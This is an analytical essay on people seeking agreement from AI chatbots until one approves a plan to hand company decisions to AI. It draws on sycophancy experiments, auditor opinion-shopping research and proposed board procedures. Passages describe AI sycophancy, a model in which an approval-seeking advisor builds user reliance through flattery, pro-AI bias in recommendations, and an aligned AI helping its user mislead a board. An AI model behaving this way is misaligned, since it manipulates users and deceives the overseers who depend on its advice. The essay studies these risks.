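The claim that sycophantic AI promotes dependence seems harder to reconcile with participants' lack of interest in extra flattery. Both could be true if people prefer a chatbot that mostly agrees with them to one that criticises them, but gain nothing from further agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled on roughly the level of agreement users like. If so, their result gives little reassurance that people won't shop for agreement. The company head can shop among existing chatbots as long as she prefers one that might answer yes to one that has just answered no.

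### Advice about giving money away

AI advice seems to change some decisions very little. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisors.

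ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. Both almost never challenged the person outright. Although ChatGPT agreed more often, people rated it considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. With both kinds of advisor, people who saw their advisor as more sycophantic also tended to see it as less manipulative.

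These differences had no clear effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. The gaps between these averages could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with ChatGPT reducing donations by roughly £10 compared with no advice.

The average might also have stayed the same if ChatGPT had encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less. Conlon and Schwardmann could detect that pattern because everyone in their experiment stated a leaning first. In the donation experiment, people with no advisor went straight to their final decision, so there is no baseline for how far the decisions of generous and reluctant people would have diverged without a chat.

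ChatGPT's recommendations may explain why it had so little effect. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. They conclude that it had accommodated the people it was advising. That is plausible, although an AI doesn't need money as people do, and advising someone to keep part of a prize isn't necessarily flattery. Either way, readers can't assume that a model would itself make the choice it recommends to a particular user.

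An AI that argues for a position has much more influence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When people didn't find out whether they had been right, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that always argued for the right answer did no better, at 38 per cent. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant far more than the unreliable one (67 against 21 per cent).

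People change their minds more easily about a physics puzzle than about how generous to be, so the subject may explain much of the contrast with the donations. But the assistants also behaved differently. One argued for a position, while the other mostly went along with the user, which gives people little reason to change. The company head gets no more feedback than the people the unreliable assistant misled. If she asks a chatbot to argue for automation, she might come to believe a bad argument, even if she only wanted something to show the board.

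### One conversation and no second try

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had one timed conversation before each decision, with a chatbot chosen by the software. They could ask for the same chatbot again or a different one, but that choice applied to a later task. People in the donation experiment also had a single live chat. Participants could reply to a point they didn't like, but neither paper describes any way to regenerate an answer, switch to another model or start again.

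This limits how far the good news applies to people who shop for agreement. The ordinary chatbot seems to have moderated people's choices because 38 per cent of its points went against their leaning, and participants saw those points whether they wanted to or not. If the company head keeps only the friendliest answer, her position is closer to that of people who used the extra-sycophantic chatbot, whose choices hardly moderated.

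Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also had nobody to convince, so they could accept a good objection and adjust their decision. The company head needs something favourable to show her board, so she has a reason to ask again even when the first answer has made her doubt the plan.

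## What changes when the plan is to hand decisions to AI?

The company head can keep seeking a yes over several months. If the answer in January is no, she can shelve the plan and ask again in February, when the chatbot may be a newer version and the company may have had a worse month. If the February answer is yes, the AI system takes over hiring and purchasing, and nobody schedules a meeting in March to ask whether people should take them back. Because the plan is reconsidered only after a no, these reviews can only move the company toward handing over the decisions.

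One-sided review is the basis of an argument that AI advisors could fail to prevent harmful delegation even if most of their advice were sound:

1. People in charge often favour delegation before they ask for advice, because it promises to save time and money or because competitors are doing it.
2. After a no they can ask again, but after a yes they act.
3. Delegation is hard to reverse once the people who used to make the decisions have left or lost their skills.
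4. Approvals therefore accumulate, even if most of the advice is against them.

If this happened in enough companies and governments, it could contribute to gradual disempowerment even though the AI advisors had mostly warned against it. This follows fairly naturally from the premises, but some of them have stronger evidence than others.

### What supports the premises

Chief executives seem keen on AI. In a Cisco survey of 2,500, reported by HR Dive, 69 per cent saw adopting AI as essential to staying competitive. The consultancy BCG found that half of chief executives believe their jobs are at risk if AI does not pay off. In another survey, described by Business Today (2026), 64 per cent were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. Cisco and BCG both profit when companies invest in AI, so their figures may be too high.

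However, people who want to use AI often don't want it to have the final say. In the same Cisco survey, 72 per cent expected humans to keep overseeing AI systems through 2030. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. They wanted more automation when they expected it to save them money, but in their written answers they often wanted AI to do most of the work while a person kept oversight or final authority. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a public survey and found that people wanted more human control in the later one. Hiring was a partial exception, because the share who would let an AI decide under human oversight rose slightly, from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent. So there is decent evidence that principals lean towards using AI, but much less that they want to hand over all of their hiring,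 as the company head does.

AI advisors may lean the same way. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that AI appeared in 75 per cent of the recommendation lists that 11 models produced on careers, study, investment and start-ups, usually in first place.

The claim that people ask again after a no and act after a yes is mostly conjecture. The Bonn experiment with coloured balls offers some support, but a laboratory game is very different from a boardroom decision. Presumably, many delegation plans are dropped after the first refusal, and others are approved but never funded.

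There is some evidence that delegation erodes skill, but most of it concerns individuals. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, cite experiments on writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better work with AI but remembered less or did worse without it. They also built a mathematical model of someone who delegates more tasks whenever the AI does better than she does. In the model, practice improves her skill and disuse erodes it, so delegating makes her less skilled, which leads her to delegate more.

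The model has two stable outcomes: a person either is fully skilled and delegates nothing, or has no skill left and delegates everything. At the paper's default settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI moves toward full delegation if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and toward full independence if they start with less. A more capable AI lowers this threshold. It also prolongs the period when delegation seems to be working, so the company head could see two years of good results while her managers were losing the ability to work without the system.

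Huang and Vishnoi present this as a guide to the general pattern, not as a calibrated model of real behaviour. It also assumes that enough practice would make the person better than the AI, which won't be true of every task.

For companies, the case rests mainly on argument. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who stop doing a task may become unable to judge whether others do it well, and that delegation could remove the work junior staff learn from. But companies can rehire, and not every lost skill is worth keeping. *Who's in Charge?* counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their own values. Someone with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars, for example, is not disempowered. By that standard, a purchasing manager's knowledge of which suppliers cut corners matters far more than her speed with order forms.

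### Twelve reviews in a year

Suppose the company head's plan is a bad one, the chatbot approves it one time in ten, and she asks once a month. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes within a year is

1 − 0.9¹² = 72 per cent.

An advisor that rightly rejects a plan nine times out of ten will probably still approve it at least once in a year of monthly reviews, and so fail to stop it. If the advisor approves the plan only one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one approval falls to 11 per cent over a year, but rises to 45 per cent over five years.

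This could happen even if the company head showed her board every answer, because she and the board could honestly regard the latest one as the most up to date. A yes that follows eight noes is weak evidence, but after eight months the earlier answers may look like old advice about an earlier version of the plan.

The result depends heavily on how hard the plan is to reverse. Suppose the company kept asking the same chatbot about the plan after adopting it, and returned the decisions to people the first time the answer was no. It would spend only about 10 per cent of its months under the AI system. If going back were so difficult that it had just a 1 per cent chance of happening in any month, that share would eventually be about 91 per cent, even if the chatbot's advice were the same. In general, if *a* is the monthly chance of adopting the plan and *r* the monthly chance of reversing it,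 the long-run share is *a* / (*a* + *r*).

### When competitors are asking too

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem that arises across people instead of over time. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few could do little harm and released them. His decision alone was enough for rabbits to become the country's most reviled pest.

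In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action that would affect everyone, and each is willing to act alone if the estimate is positive. All of them want the common good, but their estimates contain random errors, so the person who most overestimates a harmful action may go ahead with it. If each person has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts follows the same formula as the monthly reviews. In one of their examples, *p* is about 16 per cent, and with four people the chance of a mistake is about half. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, but even a reversible mistake takes effort to discover and correct.

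Now suppose that five competing companies are considering the same bad plan, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of hearing yes in any month. The chance that at least one of them hears it within a year is 45 per cent. The others can then add a true and relevant fact to their question, that a competitor has already done this. Suppose this raises their monthly chance of a yes to 10 per cent. Each company's chance of delegating within two years is then 53 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a company on its own. The monthly rates are invented, and how strongly one company's decision affects its rivals' advice is conjecture.

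The companies may not get independent answers, either. If all five consulted the same model and it always gave them all the same answer, the chance of at least one getting a yes in a given month would fall from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But all five would then get the yes in the same month, leaving no company that kept its managers for comparison.

Unlike the people in the unilateralist's curse, rival companies also don't share a goal. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model companies that know exactly what automation will do and still automate too much. When a company replaces workers, it keeps the whole saving, but those workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread across the entire industry.

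In the paper's illustrative figures, AI does for 30 cents what a worker does for a dollar, and each dollar of wages replaced costs the industry 35 cents in sales. Automating an easy task therefore saves 70 cents per dollar of wages, and the industry gains 35 cents after the lost sales. But if there are five companies, the one that automates bears only 7 cents of the lost sales and gains 63. Each further task is harder to automate, so every company eventually stops, but only after automating 1.8 times as much as would be best for the five together. As the number of companies grows, that multiple approaches 2.

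In this theory, the problem comes from lost consumer spending rather than bad advice, so good advisors wouldn't solve it. Automating that much is each company's best choice in the model whatever the others do, so a perfectly honest advisor that served only the company head would tell her to do it. Sharing information wouldn't help either, since the companies already know everything, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would correct the problem.

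When people do share a goal, Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Each person could require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting, because being the only one to act suggests that everyone else saw less reason to. The group could also vote, or defer to existing laws and institutions. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support so much caution, since much progress came from people who acted against prevailing opinion. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. A company that tries delegation early may teach everyone else something useful, if it can stop and the others wait for the results.

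### Why delegation suits shopping

Feedback on a plan to delegate decisions to AI is slow. A bad hire may take a year to show, and a company never finds out how good the people it rejected would have been. The company head can therefore rely for years on an AI's approval of the plan without learning that the approval was worthless.

Her question also mixes facts with values. The answer depends on whether the system would save money and on how much money would justify giving up the ability to hire without it. Two answers could include the same facts and still reach opposite conclusions because they give the savings different weight, and neither would contain an error that the board could point to. Shopping for a favourable answer about whether an unsafe bridge will hold is harder, because that answer requires an error in an engineer's calculations.

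The chatbot may also run on the same model as the system it is judging. If that model underrates applicants with career gaps, the same flaw may well keep it from noticing the problem when somebody asks whether it should do the hiring. Another company's chatbot would be only partly independent, because models share many errors. This argument is an inference, not a finding about delegation plans. If a consultant recommended that a company hand its purchasing to the consultant, the board would notice the conflict of interest, but it may not notice the similar problem when a chatbot assesses its own model.

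### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, has the best evidence about people ceding judgement to AI in real conversations. They used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three dangers: the conversation could lead the user to believe something false, the user was leaving moral judgements to Claude, or the user was letting Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

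Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for a severe risk of actions at odds with users' own values. These rates describe what a conversation could lead to. The researchers also found evidence that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

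Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Users mostly prompted the behaviour themselves. When Claude acted as a moral judge, for example, they had nearly always asked it for a verdict, and they rarely argued with the answer.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted moral judgements that weren't really theirs. That last result is partly due to the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Still,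 the pattern suggests that people mark an answer down when they notice the harm, and that people who have come to believe something false usually haven't noticed.

Ratings matter because developers use people's preferences in training. In one test, the researchers used an Anthropic preference model, which scores answers for this purpose, to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude. Picking answers this way didn't raise or lower the share of disempowering ones much.

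The company head would probably have given her third answer a thumbs up and the first two a thumbs down. The study can't show how common her behaviour is, since it covered consumer accounts and treated every conversation separately. Someone who got a no, opened a new chat and got a yes would have appeared as two unrelated conversations.

### Can a good advisor simply keep saying no?

The monthly calculation assumes that each review is independent of the others. An advisor that detects a plan's flaw and rejects it every time will never approve it, however long she keeps asking. It is more realistic to assume that the chatbot consistently rejects some bad plans and sometimes approves others. If it always rejects half of all bad plans and approves the other half 20 per cent of the time, the average approval rate is still 10 per cent a month, but only 47 per cent of bad plans are approved within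 a year.

This is a strong reply to the argument, and it shows why consistency in an advisor is valuable. But one reliable advisor can't protect a principal who can also consult the other advisors.

Asking again can also be right. AI systems improve, and a plan that was reckless in January may be sensible by September, so a company that never reopened the question would also be making a mistake. If the chatbot approves the plan in 10 per cent of months because the plan really is good in those months, the 72 per cent chance of at least one approval in a year is not a problem.

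Her reviews are suspect because they stop after a yes. If new facts are a reason to reconsider a no, they are equally a reason to reconsider a yes. For example, the vendor may raise its prices, or the last manager who understood the purchasing may retire.

A principal is also entitled to overrule her advisors, and sometimes she should. The company head knows things about her business that the chatbot doesn't, and she must answer for the results. She could tell the board, "The chatbot advised against this, and here is why I disagree." The board could then judge her reasons, and everyone would know whose decision it was. If she instead keeps asking until the chatbot agrees, she gets the same plan without that conversation. Giving the chatbot a veto would be a strange way to stop her from handing decisions to AI, since a veto would also give AI a decision.

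Finally, the chatbot is rarely the only check. Suppose the board independently rejects four in five of the bad plans that reach it. If she could go to the board every month the chatbot said yes, the chance of approval within a year would fall from 72 to 22 per cent. If she could go only once a year, it would fall to 14 per cent. Unlike a chatbot, a board limits the number of attempts, because it remembers what it rejected last month and loses patience. But the board's judgement is less independent if it relies on the chatbot's answer that she pasted into her proposal.

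Staff may also object, although those who expect to lose their jobs have reason to exaggerate the dangers as well as to find them. Legal action can reverse a decision, but it is often slow. In the Krafton case, the studio's manager got his job back about eight months after his dismissal, and the disputed decision did not involve replacing anyone with software. Laws also differ between countries, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the most permissive country may decide for the rest.

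### When she wants good judgement and a yes

The company head wants an intent-aligned advisor to give her good judgement about her plan and approval that she can show her board. It can give her both only if the plan is good.

The case for putting good judgement first is that she wants the plan approved mainly because she thinks it will help the company. If it would do harm, getting it approved defeats her purpose. On this view, the advisor should give her the same verdict in March as in January unless something relevant has changed, and should tell her so if she asks why.

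A model by Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, adds a reason to distrust approval as a goal. In the model, a person does what the advisor recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it, for example through flattery. If δ is 0.05 and every message has an η of 0.1, reliance levels off at about 67 per cent, wherever it started.

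Oberman shows that an advisor rewarded for approval in each round may do best by giving up some approval now to build reliance that brings more approval later. The benefit depends on how long the relationship lasts. In his worked example, the advisor's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. So a chatbot that behaved well in a short test could behave differently over a year of monthly reviews if it remembered the earlier ones. Resetting its memory often enough removes the incentive, but a chatbot with no memory also can't tell the company head that she asked the same question in January.

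The model is purely theoretical and leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. The company head is also an unusual case, because she relies on the chatbot only when it agrees with her. But her case still shows how an advisor that sought her approval could reduce her control over her own decisions without giving her orders.

There is also a good case for the chatbot doing what the company head asks. She is in charge, and an advisor that overrides her request because it thinks it knows what she really wants is making decisions for her. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if it means well. She may care more about speed than the chatbot thinks she should, or accept a risk that it would avoid. She may also want an advocate, and people don't generally think a lawyer is dishonest for arguing only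 the client's side. A chatbot that refused to write the argument for her plan, or repeated its objections every time she opened it, would be interfering with a decision that is hers to make.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. An advisor can write the best available case for a principal's plan and still advise against it when she asks for its own opinion, so she can have an advocate without anyone being misled. The positions do conflict when she asks the advisor to present that case to the board as an independent recommendation.

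What the AI should do then depends on who its principal is. If it works for the company, and the board is supposed to make the decision, a misleading page doesn't serve the principal. If it works for her personally, an AI that fits the definition has a reason to help her mislead the board, because it tries to do what she wants, and she wants the board to believe that an impartial advisor approved the plan. It could truthfully warn her in private that the plan was a mistake, as people who put their hopes in aligned AI expect, and then write the page that gets the plan approved.

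## What would make shopping for agreement harder or less misleading?

If an AI warns the company head in private and then writes her a persuasive page, her board is no better informed. The board needs to know how she got the AI's agreement. Investors have long had a similar problem with what accountants call opinion shopping, in which managers who expect an unwelcome opinion on their company's accounts can try to replace the auditor before the opinion is issued.

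### Companies that change their auditor

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and may warn in it that the company could soon fail. Early American studies compared the outgoing auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

That comparison can miss successful shopping. Suppose 100 companies are in decline, and 40 of them got an unfavourable opinion last year. This year, 60 would get one from their present auditors but only 40 from new ones. If all 100 change auditors, the number stays at 40, so changing seems to have had no effect, although it spared 20 companies an unfavourable opinion.

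Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, avoided this mistake by estimating what opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about its auditor. He described the method again when he applied it to American companies in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002). A statistical model predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has changed auditor. For each company, the model then gives

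gain from changing = P(unfavourable if it keeps its auditor) − P(unfavourable if it changes).

If companies are shopping, they should dismiss their auditors more often when this gain is large. British companies did, and so did American ones between 1996 and 1998. The American data covered 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of the dismissals, or about 140. These tended to come later in the reporting period than other dismissals, perhaps because managers waited until they had a better idea of what the old auditor would write. But Lennox inferred the motive from the pattern of dismissals, so a company that dismissed a strict auditor because they got on badly could be mistaken for a shopper.

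The American companies did this under rules that were supposed to expose it. According to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a company that changes auditors must report the change to the regulator within four business days and state whether it had any disagreements with the departing auditor. It must ask that auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and disclose any refusal to write one. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the company must also report any adverse or qualified opinions from the past two years and whether its board or audit committee approved the change.

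The company must also describe any advice the new auditor gave it before being hired on an accounting question where the old auditor took a different view, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*. In a 2008 filing reproduced by PLI, which trains lawyers, a company replacing KPMG with PwC stated that it had not consulted PwC on any such matter in the previous two years.

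These disclosures had some effect. Lennox cites research from 1982 in which share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement with its auditor, so managers who own shares have a reason to avoid a public disagreement. But disclosure did not stop shopping. Lennox found it both in the United States and in Britain, which had no comparable duty to notify the stock exchange. We don't know how much more American companies would have shopped without the rules.

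Opinion shopping also continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditors' independence. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, which linked opinion shopping to lower audit quality and more reporting failures.

Part of the trouble is that only a change of auditor triggers the disclosure. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* points out that a company can also shop by keeping an agreeable auditor. A company can also move to another office of the same audit firm, which presumably requires no filing if the legal entity stays the same. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* found that American companies got more favorable opinions about their chances of survival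 by doing this.

Those companies also tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than companies that didn't shop. Some may have changed auditors to avoid a mistaken warning, much as a principal sometimes has good reason to question a no. A rule that banned every change of auditor would leave those companies with the mistaken warning.

The rule on earlier consultations covers only the auditor the company hired, a gap that matters more for the company head's board. If managers consulted two other firms, disliked their answers and hired neither, investors would probably never learn about them. A similar rule for chatbots would require the company head to describe her third answer but not the first two.

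### The best of several ratings

Companies that issue bonds have been able to shop even more easily, by getting ratings from several agencies and publishing only the most favourable. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled a market in which every agency gives its honest estimate and investors don't allow for the ratings they can't see. The published ratings are still too high on average, because the issuer picks them.

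The size of the problem depends on how much the agencies disagree. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of their three ratings will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. On a 100-point scale, that is about 1.7 points for a simple bond, where the standard deviation might be 2 points, and 8.5 points for a complicated security where it is 10. Skreta and Veldkamp suggested that the growing complexity of securities could have inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis even if no agency had lowered its standards. A plan to hand over all of a company's hiring and purchasing is much more like the complicated security.

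In their model, more competition makes the problem worse because an issuer with more ratings to choose from can find a higher one. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* offers some support from auditing. It found that companies shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls mainly where audit firms competed hardest. More rival chatbots could likewise give the company head more chances to get a yes, though models that share most of their errors would help her less than independent agencies would help an issuer.

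Skreta and Veldkamp also considered having investors commission the ratings. This would stop the issuer from choosing, but investors could learn a rating that others had paid for, and if too few paid, nobody would produce any. A board doesn't have that problem, because asking a chatbot costs almost nothing.

### Deciding what to ask before asking it

The most direct defence against optional stopping is to fix the number of answers in advance. Fixing the wording too stops the person asking from rephrasing the question after a no. There is some evidence for this approach from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome before they saw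 the results, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care, but a fall that large suggests that some of the earlier benefits came from choosing what to report.

The rule for reading the answers has to be fixed too. With the invented chatbot from earlier, which approves 70 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, a plan that gets at least one yes in five tries is 55 per cent likely to be good. If the board requires at least three yeses from the same five tries, a plan that passes is 84 per cent likely to be good.

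Much of that improvement disappears if the chatbot makes the same mistakes every time. If it always rejects half of the bad plans and approves the other half 60 per cent of the time, requiring three yeses out of five gives 71 per cent, barely better than asking one planned question.

The company head could get around these measures by trying a dozen wordings on her own account first, then proposing the one that worked. The date on her plan would show only that she wrote it before the official answers.

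### Showing how the answers divide

If a chatbot's website gave the company head ten answers at once and showed that three favoured her plan, she would gain very little by regenerating because she would already have the favourable answers. Her board could also see that the advice was divided, which it can't learn from a single confident answer.

Ten answers give only a rough idea of how often the model approves the plan. With three yeses in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. More answers would narrow that range but take more computing, and even an exact rate of 30 per cent would not mean that the plan has a 30 per cent chance of being good. If all ten answers agree, the display may impress the board more than it should, because the answers could all contain the same error.

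There is little evidence on how people react to such displays. The four participants who saw several answers about work-life balance noticed the differences between them, but nobody in that study was seeking approval for a plan. A principal who wants a yes may read "three out of ten" as permission. She can also reword the question until the display shows eight, so showing the spread works best when somebody has settled the wording beforehand.

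### Letting someone else ask

A person with no stake in the plan has less reason to word the question to suggest the hoped-for answer, or to stop asking once that answer appears. The earlier experiments partly support this. People who only had to make a recommendation searched more evenly than people deciding for themselves, and subjects in Bonn with no money at stake were less inclined to keep drawing after bad news.

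Large companies already do something like this with auditors. An audit committee, a small group of directors, is supposed to oversee the hiring and firing of auditors so that managers can't choose their own. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. He inferred disapproval partly from how often the committees met, because companies report only whether a committee approved.

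His data could include only dismissals that went ahead, not any that a committee had prevented. Independent directors were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved of shopping. Managers may have pushed them out, or the directors may have wanted nothing more to do with the company. The person who asks the chatbot on the board's behalf therefore needs to be able to report an unfavorable answer without risking their own position, which makes the company head's assistant a poor choice.

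The company head could appoint someone to argue against her. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared this kind of artificial disagreement with real disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate, who had to criticise the group's preference regardless of their own view. The researchers then looked at whether the groups sought more information that supported their preference.

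Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search, and its effect on confidence seems to have been an important reason. People who discover that a colleague really disagrees become less sure of themselves and more interested in what they might have missed, but they can discount objections from someone who was told to object.

Telling a chatbot to play devil's advocate produces artificial disagreement, because the company head ordered the objections herself. The experiment didn't involve chatbots, so a really good list of objections might still unsettle her. But if the company has a purchasing manager who thinks the plan is a mistake, it would be more useful for him and the company head to write the factual part of the question together, each adding what the other had left out, than to have a chatbot play a part. He may be worried about his job, which is a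 reason not to let him write it alone.

This remedy mainly limits rephrasing. The company head can weaken it by choosing a colleague who already likes the plan or by supplying all the facts herself.

### Keeping every attempt

If the board could see every question and answer, it would know about the two refusals whether the company head had regenerated the answer, switched models or rephrased the question. No other remedy covers all three methods, and this one works because a yes does little harm when the reader can weigh it against the noes.

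English courts discourage parties to a lawsuit from hiring another expert witness when the first one's report is unhelpful, as Pamplin (2017) explains in *Expert selection*. The court can make its permission for a new expert conditional on the party handing over the earlier report. In a dispute about the cause of a fire, described by the law firm Stewarts, the judge confirmed that this power can extend to confidential reports written before the case began. However, someone who takes an expert's advice privately, before the formal process starts, can generally keep that advice private.

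The same limit would apply to almost any rule about chatbots. The company's software might record everything the company head asks at work, but she could use a different chatbot on her own phone. She could also delete the record, as Krafton's chief executive did with some of his ChatGPT conversations.

According to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the court quoted his surviving conversations at length and relied on them as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. The ruling set no new legal standard for AI, but the deletions could still count against Krafton when the court considers damages. The case gives executives a good reason not to ask a chatbot how to do something they have just been told they can't do.

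An executive might also draw a less helpful lesson and have the company's lawyers put her questions to the chatbot, in the hope that any refusals would stay confidential. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that the conversations were not privileged because they had not come through a lawyer, so Krafton couldn't keep them out of court as confidential legal advice. Dhanawade and colleagues describe this area of law as developing rapidly, so she couldn't be sure that using lawyers would work.

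If only a court can demand the logs, they can't help a board that has to decide next week. Most bad plans never lead to a lawsuit, and by the time one does, the managers who knew how to do the purchasing may have left.

If the board could read the logs whenever it liked, people would lose privacy. Questions about hiring can contain the names of applicants and complaints about staff. A manager may want to ask whether a plan would ruin her department before she is ready to raise the concern with anyone. If she knows that directors will read the conversation, she may not ask, and the company would lose a warning. The company head could also decide to ask only one carefully slanted question, for fear that a second would look bad on the record.

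A narrower record would avoid much of this. The company could keep a separate account for advice that goes into a proposal, and log everything in that account and nothing else. The company head could then think in private elsewhere, but she would inevitably be able to rehearse there too. I expect most boards would accept this, as long as they remember that someone may have rehearsed even if the log shows no sign of it.

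### A procedure for the company head

Together, these four remedies take an afternoon. The company head's board could ask her to do the following before it considers her proposal.

1. A director with no part in the plan takes charge of the questions and answers.
2. The company head and someone who opposes the plan agree on a page of facts, including the vendor's record and what it would cost to go back.
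3. The director adds a neutral question with several options, such as full automation, a trial in one department, or no change.
4. The board decides in advance to collect ten answers from each of three models, and what result it would treat as support.
5. The director collects all thirty answers in new chats, keeps them, and reports how they divide, along with the best argument for each option.
6. The board sets a date to repeat the exercise, whatever it decides.

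Suppose 4 of the 30 answers recommend full automation, 17 recommend a trial and 9 recommend no change. Under the old arrangement, the company head could have pasted any of the 4 into her proposal. Now the board can see that most of the answers recommend a trial, and can read the reasons. It should still treat the 30 answers as one or two opinions, since the models share so many errors, and it should still call companies that use the vendor's system.

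The last step addresses the one-sided reviews that made it so easy to drift into delegation. The board will reconsider the plan on the same date whether it adopts or rejects it.

If the company head disagrees with the result, she can still argue for full automation in her own name.

### When the advisor knows about the other advice

A chatbot that remembered January's conversation could tell the company head in February that it had already advised against the plan, and ask what had changed. This would make regeneration and repeated reviews harder, because she would have to give a reason for asking again.

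There doesn't seem to be a direct test of whether memory of earlier answers would help. Seeing an earlier answer would probably make a model more consistent, but copies of a model that read one another's answers became more alike without becoming more accurate. A mistaken "no" in January could therefore persist after the facts had changed. Memory wouldn't make the model firm, either. In the T-shirt experiment, Claude could see the price it had just recommended and still abandoned it when the user pushed back. The company head could also turn the memory off or ask another company's chatbot, which would have no record of her earlier conversations.

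Human advisors can give worse advice when they know the person they are advising will also hear from someone else. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, showed advisors a grid of 900 dots, told them that 301 were filled in, and had them advise someone who could see only nine dots on how many were filled in. That person earned $5 for an accurate estimate, but the advisor earned up to $10 if the estimate was too high. Some advisors knew that the person would also hear from a second advisor, who was paid for accuracy but had to judge the number by eye.

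Advisors who knew about the second opinion exaggerated by 173 dots on average, compared with 105 among the rest. They also said they cared more about their own payoff. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that a second opinion gives advisors an excuse, because the client has shown distrust and can get advice elsewhere. In another experiment, the mere possibility that the client would pay $2 for a second opinion had a similar effect.

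The second opinion made the first one worse, but clients were still better off with two advisors. In the first experiment, 48 per cent of those with two advisors got within 10 dots of the right number, compared with 29 per cent of those who had only the biased advisor.

A third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. When the second advisor knew the exact number and cost 50 cents, the first advisors exaggerated by about 70 dots. In the other three conditions, where the second advisor had seen the grid for only ten seconds, cost $3, or both, the first advisors exaggerated by an average of 138 dots. Advisors seem to exaggerate less when someone competent is likely to check their work.

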